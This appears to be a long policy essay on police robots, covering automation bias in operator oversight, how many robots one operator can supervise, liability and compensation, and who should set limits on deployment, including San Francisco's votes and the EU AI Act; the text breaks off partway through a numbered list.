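Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't blindly trust AI. This is fair, but officers trusted unexpected advice only slightly less than advice they expected, and still rated it above the middle of the scale. The results also suggest that if officers accept advice because it confirms what they already think, they will miss the machine's mistakes when those mistakes match their expectations. For example, an officer who expects an armed man is unlikely to question a false "handgun" label.

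This experiment is closer to police work than Holbrook and colleagues' because the participants were officers and the task was familiar. But it was an online survey without a robot or a real suspect, and the officers had not used the system before. After months with a machine that was usually right, they might check it less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

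In an experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time after receiving advice, and the other participants 23%. The paper's text gives rates about half as high, with a similar gap between the groups.

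Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have helped, though they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who know the answer have less reason to take advice. Some of the advice was also correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. For police, this suggests training operators to read drone video as well as teaching them about automation bias.

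Working with a robot for months doesn't seem to make people resist its advice. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in command exercises, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a written dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

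The cadets may therefore have been deferring to advisers in general, not just to machines. Some may also have changed their answer only because someone asked them again, since no group answered a second time without advice. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the advice made decisions worse.

Expertise probably reduces automation bias on familiar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks that matched their work, while several of the others used paid online workers who knew little about the task. The student results therefore probably overstate how often a trained operator would defer to the robot, though an officer with 20 years of street experience may still be new to supervising robots.

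Better explanations haven't solved the problem so far. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a predictive-policing experiment with lay people and retired police officers. Explanations that combined text and pictures raised the officers' trust but didn't improve decisions, which fits the Dutch result. Before a department responds to Joh's objection by buying software that explains its output, it should test whether operators catch more errors with it.

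A department also cannot rely on how careful its operators seem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but still missed hidden defects, and they were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many. Checking code differs greatly from watching a street, so the size of the effect may be different for police robots. None of these experiments put trained operators in charge of real police robots. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same gap in research on AI oversight generally, where most experiments use artificial checking tasks.

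### How many robots can one person supervise?

Departments have a financial reason to give each operator several robots. As Joh notes of military robots, they wouldn't increase efficiency if each needed its own operator. A common estimate of the limit, from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), uses two numbers: the time *N* that a robot can work without attention, and the time *I* that it then needs from the operator. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to *N*/*I* others, so the total is

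*N*/*I* + 1.

If a robot can patrol alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can supervise up to 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. If that person needs another minute to work out where the robot is and what has happened, the limit falls to about four.

The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time, at perfect intervals, but real requests overlap. The table uses the same averages of ten and two minutes, but both times vary at random, as in a standard queueing model. It also assumes that the operator handles requests in order and does nothing else.

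| Robots per operator | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait | Requests still waiting after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 20 seconds | 13% |
| 3 | 32% | 45 seconds | 26% |
| 4 | 47% | 1 minute 18 seconds | 40% |
| 6 | 72% | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 65% |

With six robots, the operator is busy about 80% of the time. If each robot gave the operator 30 seconds to veto an action and then proceeded, the department would say that it had a human on the loop, but in 65% of cases the robot would act before the operator had begun to look.

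The most dangerous moments are often when every robot needs help at once. If fireworks go off and all six robots report gunfire, an operator who spends two minutes on each reaches the last one after ten minutes, and the average wait is five minutes.

Whether such a wait is acceptable depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A robot standing beside an open gate can wait ten minutes, but one that blocks a man's way while it waits for permission to detain him has already detained him. A department should set the number of robots so that operators can answer the most serious requests within an acceptable time. If a robot requests permission for a coercive act and gets no answer, it should not proceed.

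The estimate also fails if robots can't detect when they need help. A robot that has mistaken a clarinet for a rifle, for example, doesn't alert an operator to the mistake. *N* should therefore be the time until a situation may require human judgement, even if the robot reports no problem. For a robot moving through a crowd, this could be a few seconds, and the formula would then give one operator per robot.

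### Should the law still require human oversight?

Governments often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty or controversial software seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

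Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency could go ahead. For a police robot, having an officer approve every stop would no longer be enough, and the department would have to show how many wrongful stops its officers prevented in tests.

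Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that adding a human often fails. They argue that lawmakers tend to assume the combination will have the strengths of both human and machine, when it can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. They propose that lawmakers regulate the human and the machine as a single system, state what the human is there to do, such as correcting errors, explaining a decision or treating people with dignity, and design the job so that someone can do it. Their proposal draws on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where the rules also cover how people will work with the equipment.

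The two positions are largely compatible. Better design can't help if the operator has half a second to decide, and a department applying Green's test would discover this before deploying the robot. Where a task does allow time for a check, such as reviewing a parking fine, the approach of Crootof and colleagues offers a way to pass the test. Police departments should meet Green's burden of proof before buying robots, because a department that already owns them will be reluctant to conclude that nobody can supervise them.

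A test showing that human oversight doesn't work also doesn't justify letting the robot act alone. If operators approve 97% of false alerts, removing them saves money but doesn't make the alerts more accurate. The department could give the task back to officers or limit the robot to the parts where its mistakes are harmless.

### Repairs that a department could test

Having the operator record a judgement before he sees the machine's advice is not enough to prevent overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues had participants do this, and most still reversed their judgement when the robot disagreed. The researchers suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, or advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust.

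Disagreements between the operator and the software would be more useful if the department sent them to a second person who sees neither answer. For example, if the operator has recorded "no weapon" and the software then reports a gun, no coercive act would follow until that person had reviewed the case. This suits decisions that can wait a minute but not warnings that officers need immediately, so officers could still get a general alert to take cover.

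Recording judgements first also produces data on the robot's accuracy. In the example above, a robot that was right 90% of the time disagreed with the person in about 32% of cases, and a robot that guessed disagreed in 50%. Over 200 cases, the department would expect about 65 disagreements with the good robot and 100 with the guessing one, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The department could therefore use the records to find a fault that no single operator would notice.

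Another remedy is to mix in test cases to which the department knows the answer. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and tells the screener afterwards. A police department could insert false alerts among the real ones and count how many its operators reject. If they reject 40 out of 50, they catch about 80% of the false alerts, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. The test cases should also include real guns, because an operator who sees almost nothing but false alarms may learn to dismiss everything.

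Such tests may lead an operator to assume that a real emergency is another test. The software should reveal each test immediately after the operator's decision, and nobody should send officers to one. A department should switch the tests off during a major incident.

Refusing a robot's request should take an operator no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction required extra work. Operators would probably also refuse fewer mistaken requests if they could approve with one click but had to write a reason for refusing. If the department wants reasons, it should ask for them in both cases, at least before a coercive act.

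### Does a human decision make someone responsible?

Some people would require a human decision even if the human caught no mistakes at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When police wrongly harm someone, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. A machine can't answer for anything, because nobody can usefully punish it or ask it to justify itself.
3. If a machine decides alone, there is nobody to hold responsible.
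4. So a human must make the decision.

Step 3 is the weakest. Even when a robot acts alone, somebody bought it, chose its settings and sent it out. A police chief can answer for those decisions, just as an employer can answer for an unsafe factory in which no particular worker did anything wrong. Responsibility for the Dallas bomb was easy to assign because Chief Brown chose the plan himself. A robot patrol might involve a dozen people, each of whom could blame another, but the department can avoid this by naming in advance the official responsible for each type of deployment.

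Requiring a human decision can also put the blame on the wrong person. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, and many accounts blamed them. Elish argues that the automation helped create the conditions for those mistakes, because it had left the pilots with little practice at this kind of flying and then handed them control in an emergency.

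The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is a closer parallel to a self-driving patrol car. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

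Uber's driver bears some of the blame, because she might have braked in time if she had watched the road. But people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours when they rarely have to intervene, and only Uber could redesign the job. The deputy who will ride in Miami-Dade's patrol car during the pilot could be in a similar position if the car starts driving itself.

The argument from responsibility therefore works only if the human had real control. It is unfair to punish an operator who had three seconds to decide, a blurred picture and six robots to supervise. It also does little to prevent the next mistake, since his replacement will work under the same conditions. The person who assigned him six robots could have prevented the mistake and should answer for that decision.

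Having a human decide still helps somewhat with accountability. Someone the police wrongly detained can ask the officer why he approved the stop, and the officer has to give a reason that a court can examine. But if the officer can only say that he followed the recommendation on his screen, the victim learns little more than he would from the robot's log.

### Suing the police

In the United States, people can sue police officers for violating their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity blocks a claim for damages unless the facts show a violation and earlier law had "clearly established" the right. The Supreme Court justifies this immunity on the ground that officials need room to make reasonable mistakes.

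Isaacs and colleagues say that, in practice, victims need a precedent with almost identical facts. In *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), a man sued over injuries from a police dog. An earlier case had established that officers may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but this didn't help him because he had been sitting with his arms raised.

Police robots will keep creating situations that no court has considered. If sitting rather than lying down is enough to distinguish a case from earlier ones, a new sensor or software update may be enough too. The first victims of each new function would then often go without compensation, even when a court agrees that the police violated their rights. Isaacs and colleagues add that even when victims win, individual officers seldom pay, because their employers cover the cost. The threat of personal liability therefore does less to make officers careful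 than is assumed in the law.

Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. Robots might make this easier to prove. A city can say that an officer who made a bad stop ignored his training, but if a robot makes one because the department set its alert threshold too low or gave one operator 20 robots, the cause is a recorded choice that applied to everyone. A court could reasonably treat such a choice as policy, though it is too early to know whether courts will.

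### When should the manufacturer pay?

Qualified immunity may push victims to sue the robot's manufacturer instead. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish three situations.

If the robot works as designed but police use it for a harmful purpose, such as attacking a suspect out of malice, the police should be liable. The manufacturer might share liability if it should have foreseen a pattern of misuse and failed to build in a safeguard, for example a lock on the weapon.

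If the police give the robot a proper task and it malfunctions, as when a patrol robot runs into a bystander, the manufacturer should normally pay. But the police may also be at fault if they sent it somewhere unsuitable. Isaacs and colleagues mention the nearly 400-pound patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, with its crowds, narrow platforms and deep tracks.

The robot may also complete a proper task in a harmful way that nobody predicted. For instance, it might catch a fleeing robber but injure people on the pavement. In such a case, Isaacs and colleagues would consider holding the manufacturer liable for an unsafe product and the police liable for not supervising the robot closely.

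A victim may find it hard to tell a malfunction from misuse, because the police and the manufacturer hold the data. Isaacs and colleagues discuss a proposal to let a court infer from the nature of an accident that the software was faulty. The manufacturer could then use the robot's records to show that it wasn't. This puts the burden on the party that can best explain what happened, but it would work only if the law also required the manufacturer to keep the records.

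As cars become more automated, liability usually shifts from the driver to the manufacturer. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that policing may need the opposite rule, with the operator bearing more liability as robots become more autonomous. They argue that self-driving cars are expected to be safer than human drivers, whereas there was no evidence when they wrote in 2023 that robots judged people's behaviour better than officers do. Greater liability would discourage police from automating such judgements.

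The incentive is sound, but it should fall on the department, because an individual operator usually doesn't decide how autonomous the robot is or how many other robots he has to watch. Making him personally liable for whatever the robot did unsupervised would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

### A compensation fund

Isaacs and colleagues expect some victims to go uncompensated whatever the courts do, so they propose a fund outside the ordinary courts, modeled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The US Congress created that program in the 1980s to pay people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on vaccines funds it.

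Manufacturers and police departments would pay into the robot fund, and a special court would decide claims. The fund would cover violations of constitutional rights as well as physical injuries. Qualified immunity wouldn't apply, because the victim would claim against the fund, not an officer. A victim could still sue, but the fund would account for any damages so that nobody was paid twice. Isaacs and colleagues also consider a government insurance scheme with premiums based on risk.

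Regulators would set a separate tax for each product, based partly on its safety features and past claims. In an invented example, police use 2,000 robots, which lead to 40 successful claims a year averaging $25,000 each. The fund needs $1 million, or $500 per robot. If one model makes up 200 of the robots but leads to half of the claims, its tax would be $2,500 per robot, and the tax on the others would fall to about $278. This difference would give departments a reason to buy the safer models.

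However, a tax based only on the robot's model would miss dangerous use. Two cities might own the same model, but one might assign each operator two robots and the other 20. The tax should therefore also depend on each department's record.

Wrongful stops would be harder to compensate than physical injuries. A vaccine injury usually leaves medical evidence, but a person whom a robot has wrongly held for 15 minutes may have no bills and no lasting injury. If the fund paid only for measurable losses, the most common harm from patrol robots might cost the police nothing. A fixed minimum payment for each wrongful detention would avoid this and spare victims a dispute over the value of their lost freedom.

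The fund could also make it easier for a city to pay for mistakes without correcting them. To prevent this, the fund should publish every successful claim with the robot's model, its software version and the number of robots the operator was supervising. Other departments could then check whether they faced the same risk, and later victims could use the record to show that a city had known about the danger.

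## Who sets the limits before deployment

Limits on what a police robot may do alone can prevent some of the harm that a compensation fund can only pay for afterwards, but somebody has to set them before the robot is deployed. Legislators, lawyers, engineers, police commanders and manufacturers all have a claim to set them, and each group knows things that the others don't.

### Four questions in one limit

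Suppose a city wants a robot to fine drivers who stop in a bus lane, without an officer approving each fine. Whoever decides whether to allow this must answer four questions, and no single kind of expert can answer them all.

| Question | Who can answer it | What they need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law permit it? | Lawyers and, in a dispute, judges | Exactly what the robot does |
| Will the public accept it? | Residents and their elected representatives | How often the robot is wrong, and about whom |
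| Can the machine do it reliably? | Engineers and independent testers | What counts as a correct fine, and how many errors are too many |
| Can officers work with it? | Operators, supervisors and researchers who study such jobs | How many cases the robot will send them, and how long each takes |

Engineers can't count the robot's mistakes until a lawyer has defined a correct fine, for example by deciding whether a taxi driver who stops to help a passenger into a wheelchair has committed an offence. Supervisors can't plan for appeals until the engineers have estimated how many drivers the robot will fine. Residents need to know the error rate before they can sensibly accept the robot, but the engineers can't design a test without knowing what error rate residents would tolerate.

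Elected representatives can break this circle by deciding twice. Before the tests, they state the robot's purpose and the highest error rate they would accept. Afterwards, they use the results to decide whether to deploy the robot.

Voters often reject machines that are lawful and effective, so public acceptance has to be considered separately. *Speeding into the Future*, an article on automated traffic enforcement, cites a 2016 study from Montgomery County, Maryland, which found that drivers on roads with speed cameras were 62% less likely to exceed the limit by more than ten miles per hour. Yet voters rejected speed or red-light cameras in 39 of 43 local referendums, and 18 states and 36 cities have banned them. Many people considered the fines excessive and thought the cameras were meant to raise money. A more accurate camera wouldn't meet that objection, though a lower fine might. Public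 acceptance also can't settle whether a robot is lawful, because most voters might accept one that mostly stops other people.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Engineers who automate a law make legal choices even if nobody has asked them to. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti demonstrated this in 2013 by giving 52 third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, two weeks to write programs that found speeding violations and issued mock tickets. The students received the speeds that a Toyota Prius had recorded on a commute and a file of speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the set-up.

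The students worked in three groups. One had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a written specification and a spoken briefing on it. A lawyer and a computer scientist had checked the specification for accuracy.

The drive lasted about an hour, and the programmers did not collaborate. According to Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers later wrote that a typical driver could have collected more than 500 tickets on that trip. The route had at most two police cars on a given day, and often none.

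An invented example shows how the same speeds can produce such different totals. A car records its speed once a second on a road with a limit of 50 miles per hour. The driver drives at 53 miles per hour for 200 seconds, slows briefly below the limit, drives at 54 for 100 seconds, slows again, and then drives at 62 for 20 seconds to overtake a lorry.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 320 |
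| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 mph above it | 1 |
| One for each such stretch that lasts at least 30 seconds | 0 |

All four programs would calculate the same speed for the car. They differ in what counts as one offence and how much speeding to allow, which are questions for a legislature or a court. An officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide whether 320 readings count as one offence or 320, because he takes one reading and stops the car.

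A program without any margin would fine drivers for speeding they could hardly prevent, because the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the programmers told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own software, though one said she would if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

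Some of the variation came from differences in the instructions. A program that enforces the letter of the law should issue more tickets than one that enforces its intent, so the full range overstates how much programmers with the same instructions would differ. The programmers were also students without legal training, while a robot manufacturer can hire lawyers. But a manufacturer's engineers would face the same choices, and a city that buys the robot might never learn what they chose. The researchers therefore warned against leaving outside contractors to translate law into code, and wanted the code open to examination.

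### What a legal specification can settle

The researchers reported that the written specification reduced the differences between the programs but didn't eliminate them. A specification can require every programmer to treat an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence, but programmers still have to decide any question its drafters missed, such as what to do when the sensor fails for three seconds in the middle of a stretch.

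Programs can agree and still all be wrong. If the drafters had specified one ticket per reading, every program that followed their instructions would have issued hundreds of tickets. The lawyer's review made the software more predictable, but someone with authority still had to decide whether the rule was good.

Putting someone with legal training on the programming team doesn't solve the problem by itself. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that tells people how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice the errors.

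This was a small study, and the researchers deliberately chose a statute that was vague in places. A rule about bus lanes should be easier to program. But the participants' failure to notice their errors is worrying for any police robot, because a team that believes its program is correct has no reason to ask for help. Real agencies have made similar mistakes. Escher and colleagues mention benefits software in Colorado that asked food assistance applicants whether they were beggars, although the word appeared nowhere in the law or the official guidance.

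A city could test its own specification by adapting the speed-limit experiment. It would give the specification to two programming teams that don't talk to each other and run both programs on the same recordings. Whenever the programs disagreed, a lawyer would decide which result was right and add the answer to the specification. This wouldn't catch mistakes that both teams made, so the lawyer should also prepare cases with known answers before seeing either program.

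### City councils and national rules

The argument for having legislators set the limits is that the police, as an executive agency, need democratic permission for activities that may restrict people's rights. Isaacs and colleagues report that the NYPD acquired its K5 and Spot robots without authorisation or money from the city council, because it paid with the proceeds of seized property. In Asheville, North Carolina, police started a drone programme without giving the public a clear opportunity to comment.

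Isaacs and colleagues want lawmakers to define each robot narrowly and authorise only what they have defined. Such definitions soon go out of date. This is useful here, though it would be a defect in most technology laws, because the police must return to elected representatives when a new robot can do things that the old permission didn't cover. If the law permitted "robots for patrol", a department could add face recognition by installing an update, but it would need new permission if the law only allowed a particular wheeled robot to film a particular car park.

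A legislature can't usefully debate every change to a robot's parts, such as its batteries or wheels. Courts might well find that police need special authorisation for a robot that uses force but not for a bomb-disposal robot. A sensible law would therefore require new permission when a change affects what the robot can learn about people or do to them.

In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh argues for national rules. The US Justice Department gave local police more than $20 million for body cameras in 2015, and many departments adopted them before writing detailed policies. Seattle for a time put all the footage from its pilot on YouTube, while other departments released footage only when a court ordered it. Joh considers such variation much more dangerous for machines that can use force.

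She proposes a federal robotics commission to build expertise and advise lawmakers at every level. The US government can't order local police to adopt its policies, but it can attach conditions to its money. For example, a department might receive a grant for robots only if it already had specific guidelines on deadly force. A wealthy department could avoid the conditions by refusing the grant, and a future administration could drop them.

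The two proposals can be combined. Every city would benefit from the same national test of whether a robot brakes in time for a child, since the result doesn't depend on local politics, but whether robots should patrol a particular housing estate depends on the people who live there. A national body could set minimum standards and prohibit some uses everywhere, leaving each city to decide whether it wants a robot at all. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that requiring both a state legislature and a city council to approve every use could be too slow. They suggest state regulation that reserves certain decisions, such as where the robots go, for local government.

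### San Francisco's two votes

California requires local approval for many police robots. Assembly Bill 481, in force since 2022, covers "military equipment", which includes drones and remotely piloted ground vehicles. Before police buy or use such equipment, their governing body, usually a city council or county board, must approve a policy for it in public. The police must publish a draft at least 30 days before the hearing. The governing body may approve the equipment only if it finds, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety and that the policy protects people's rights. It then reviews its approval every year.

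In San Francisco, this law led to a debate about robots that the police already owned. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a sentence forbidding police to use robots for force against any person. The police replaced it with one that would have allowed deadly force when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was good enough. They said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might attach explosives, as Dallas police had done.

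The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022, after amending it so that only a few senior officers could authorize deadly force. Protests followed. A week later, at a second vote that is usually a formality, the board reversed itself and prohibited deadly force by robots for the time being.

The law made the police ask for approval. Without it, they might have written the permission into an internal manual or improvised in an emergency. But the reversal suggests that the supervisors hadn't found out what residents would accept before they first voted, and publishing a draft does little to reveal that if hardly anyone reads it.

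AB 481 also doesn't require test results. The supervisors could debate whether robots should ever kill, but the law didn't require the police to show how accurately an operator could place an explosive or what the blast would do to people in the next room. A council that receives a list of 40 kinds of equipment may approve most of them with little discussion, even if no one has shown that they work.

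In March 2024, San Francisco voters loosened a different set of rules by passing Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it to the board. Supporters can reasonably argue that a trial gives the board better information than sales material does, but it also exposes residents to the errors of a technology their representatives haven't yet examined. Running the trial without letting the results affect anyone would be safer.

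New York City gives its council less control. Under the POST Act of 2020, the NYPD has to publish a policy on each surveillance technology and take public comments, but the council gets no vote. The department's 2026 robot policy, which forbids routine patrol, is stricter than many laws would be, but the department wrote it and can later propose a looser one.

State legislatures have paid more attention to police report-writing software than to police robots. In 2025 California and Utah passed laws requiring police to disclose when they have used generative AI to write a report. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also requires the officer to sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Somebody can read and correct a report before it goes to court, whereas a law on robots would have to cover actions that may be over before anyone can check them.

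### What police commanders can decide

Police commanders have a good claim to set some limits, because they know how officers work. For example, a lawyer may write that an operator must confirm every alert, and an engineer may find that each confirmation takes only ten seconds. But a night supervisor who knows that the same operator also answers the radio can tell them that he will miss alerts on Saturday nights, however good the software is.

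Commanders can also act faster than legislators. If a robot starts blocking a hospital entrance, somebody has to suspend it within minutes, before a council could meet. Commanders are responsible for the safety of their officers too, who may die if a rule prevents them from using a robot that could help.

Police departments would have a conflict of interest in setting their own limits. A police chief who has spent a lot of money on robots has reasons to find them useful, and the people whom the robots wrongly stop don't report to him. Chula Vista's police did much more than the law required. According to Isaacs and colleagues, they held town halls before their drone programme started, published the policy for comment, and put flight data on a public website. The researchers consider this exceptional and doubt that small departments could afford comparable operator training.

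Commanders should therefore be allowed to narrow a robot's limits at any time, but not to widen them. A chief could withdraw a patrol robot from a street after problems on a single night, but would have to ask the council before letting it issue fines there.

### Tests and certificates

The case for having engineers and independent testers set the limits is strongest for faults that a council can't see. Two robots may perform equally well in a demonstration even if one loses its radio link whenever a lorry passes. Isaacs and colleagues want safety thresholds for manufacturers and, eventually, a government agency that tests and licenses police robots before anyone may sell them. A single agency could pay for tests that are too expensive for a department with 12 officers.

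The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the standards organisation ASTM have already done part of the necessary work by developing test methods for rescue and bomb-disposal robots. The tests use standard stairs, ramps, gaps and objects to grip, and measure how well the operator and the robot perform together. This suits a PackBot, whose operator makes the decisions, but the tests do not measure whether a patrol robot correctly recognises an offence.

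Licensing for police robots could follow the model used for police body armour. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, runs a programme in which independent laboratories shoot at samples of a vest. Police can spend money from a federal vest grant scheme only on models that meet the institute's standard. If a robot grant worked the same way, Joh's funding conditions would include a technical test as well as a written policy.

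Unlike a vest, however, a robot may perform differently in Phoenix than in Boston, because its camera may work well in dry sunlight and badly in snow. A national certificate would therefore suit braking, batteries, resistance to hacking and the response to a lost radio link, but each city would have to test whether the robot recognises offences on local streets.

Testers also shouldn't decide how many mistakes are acceptable. They can report that a robot wrongly fines one driver in 500, but a council has to decide whether that is good enough. Shay and her colleagues suggested a standards committee for automated enforcement. If the council leaves the decision to such a committee, engineers will again be making a legal choice, in a meeting that few residents know about. The committee would need lawyers, police and members of the public as well as engineers, and elected representatives should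 approve any error rate it proposes.

### Promises by manufacturers

Manufacturers know their robots best and can impose a limit in every country on the same day. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans for the robots where possible. A police chief who wants an armed robot like Spot would have to find another supplier or modify Spot against Boston Dynamics' wishes.

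He could buy from another supplier, such as Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the letter and has shown a robot dog with a firearm. A new owner could withdraw a company's promise, and the letter gives people harmed by a broken promise no right to compensation. The letter also does not address fines, tracking or detention, which need no weapon.

A city can make such a promise more useful by writing it into the purchase contract, with a penalty for breaking it. Isaacs and colleagues also want manufacturers to vet their police customers and to have the means to disable or take back a robot that a department misuses. But a company that switched off a robot during a siege could endanger a hostage, and so could a hacker with the same access. The contract should therefore limit the power to disable, letting the company block particular functions, such as autonomous patrol, while an operator keeps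 manual control.

Axon's experience shows how little an internal ethics board can do when the company's leaders disagree with it. Axon, which makes the Taser, had asked outside experts to advise it on new products. In 2022 the company wanted to try Taser drones with a few police departments, and the board voted eight to four against the trial. Isaacs and colleagues say the board cited the weak oversight and limited liability of American police.

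Later that spring, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and that it wanted to put them in schools and other places. This plan was much larger than the one the board had rejected. Nine of the 12 board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Isaacs's co-author Barry Friedman was one of the nine, so the account he and Isaacs wrote of the board comes partly from a participant.

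After a shocking crime, a company especially needs somebody to ask whether its drone could get through a closed classroom door. This is true even if, as Axon could argue, the board had considered an ordinary police pilot and Uvalde had changed what was at stake. The board could only advise, and its members' strongest available protest was to resign. Their resignations apparently worked, since Axon stopped, but the company has said that the idea remains open. A regulator could block such a project by refusing a licence.

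### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such limits into general law. Its AI Act treats some police systems as "high-risk", which means that the maker and the police have to meet certain duties before using them. The list for law enforcement covers systems that do the following:

- assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- work as lie detectors or similar tools
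- evaluate the reliability of evidence
- assess a person's risk of offending, where this doesn't rest solely on profiling or personality traits
- profile people in the course of an investigation

A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A patrol robot that recognises faces or gives pedestrians a risk score would therefore be high-risk. A robot that only follows a route and avoids obstacles isn't on this list, although other product-safety rules may apply.

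The Act's high-risk list doesn't clearly cover some important police functions. Software that labels an object "handgun" doesn't profile anyone or identify a face, yet it may determine whether officers shoot. A robot that fines drivers for stopping in bus lanes reads number plates but doesn't assess anyone's character. The Law Enforcement Directive may restrict its automatic decisions, but the Act's high-risk duties may not apply. A city therefore can't assume that a robot missing from the list is safe to operate unsupervised.

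Article 14 of the Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the police to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

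For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The police are exempt if this requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, so the Act's strongest form of oversight may be missing where a mistake can lead to an arrest. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A department could formally comply with operators who approve nearly everything, unless the authorities interpret "effectively" strictly and ask for test results.

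Before police first use one of the listed systems, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The police then notify the authority that supervises the market. They don't need a vote by elected representatives. The public will see less about police systems than about most others, because police entries go into a non-public part of the EU's register.

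The maker must separately check that the system complies with the Act. For most of the listed police uses, it may do this without an outside laboratory. It must repeat the check after a substantial modification, but changes it planned and documented from the start don't count. This exception is useful for robots that receive frequent updates, but it gives makers an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as the authorities will accept.

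Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. European police therefore have more than a year to buy robots before the high-risk duties apply. Until then, a city can require an assessment in its contract.

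### A workable order

The bus-lane robot shows how a city could put all these decisions in order:

1. The council authorises one use. It permits one model of robot to photograph vehicles in the bus lanes of three named streets for a year, prohibits face recognition, and sets a limit of one wrongful fine in 500.
2. A lawyer, an engineer and a traffic officer write the legal specification. It says how long a car must stand still, which excuses count and when a second fine is allowed. Two separate teams program it, and the lawyer resolves every difference between their results.
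3. Independent testers publish a test plan before they see any results. It states the weather, traffic and light in which they will test, and how many cases they need for the council's limit, which is about 1,500 without a wrongful fine by the rule of three described earlier.
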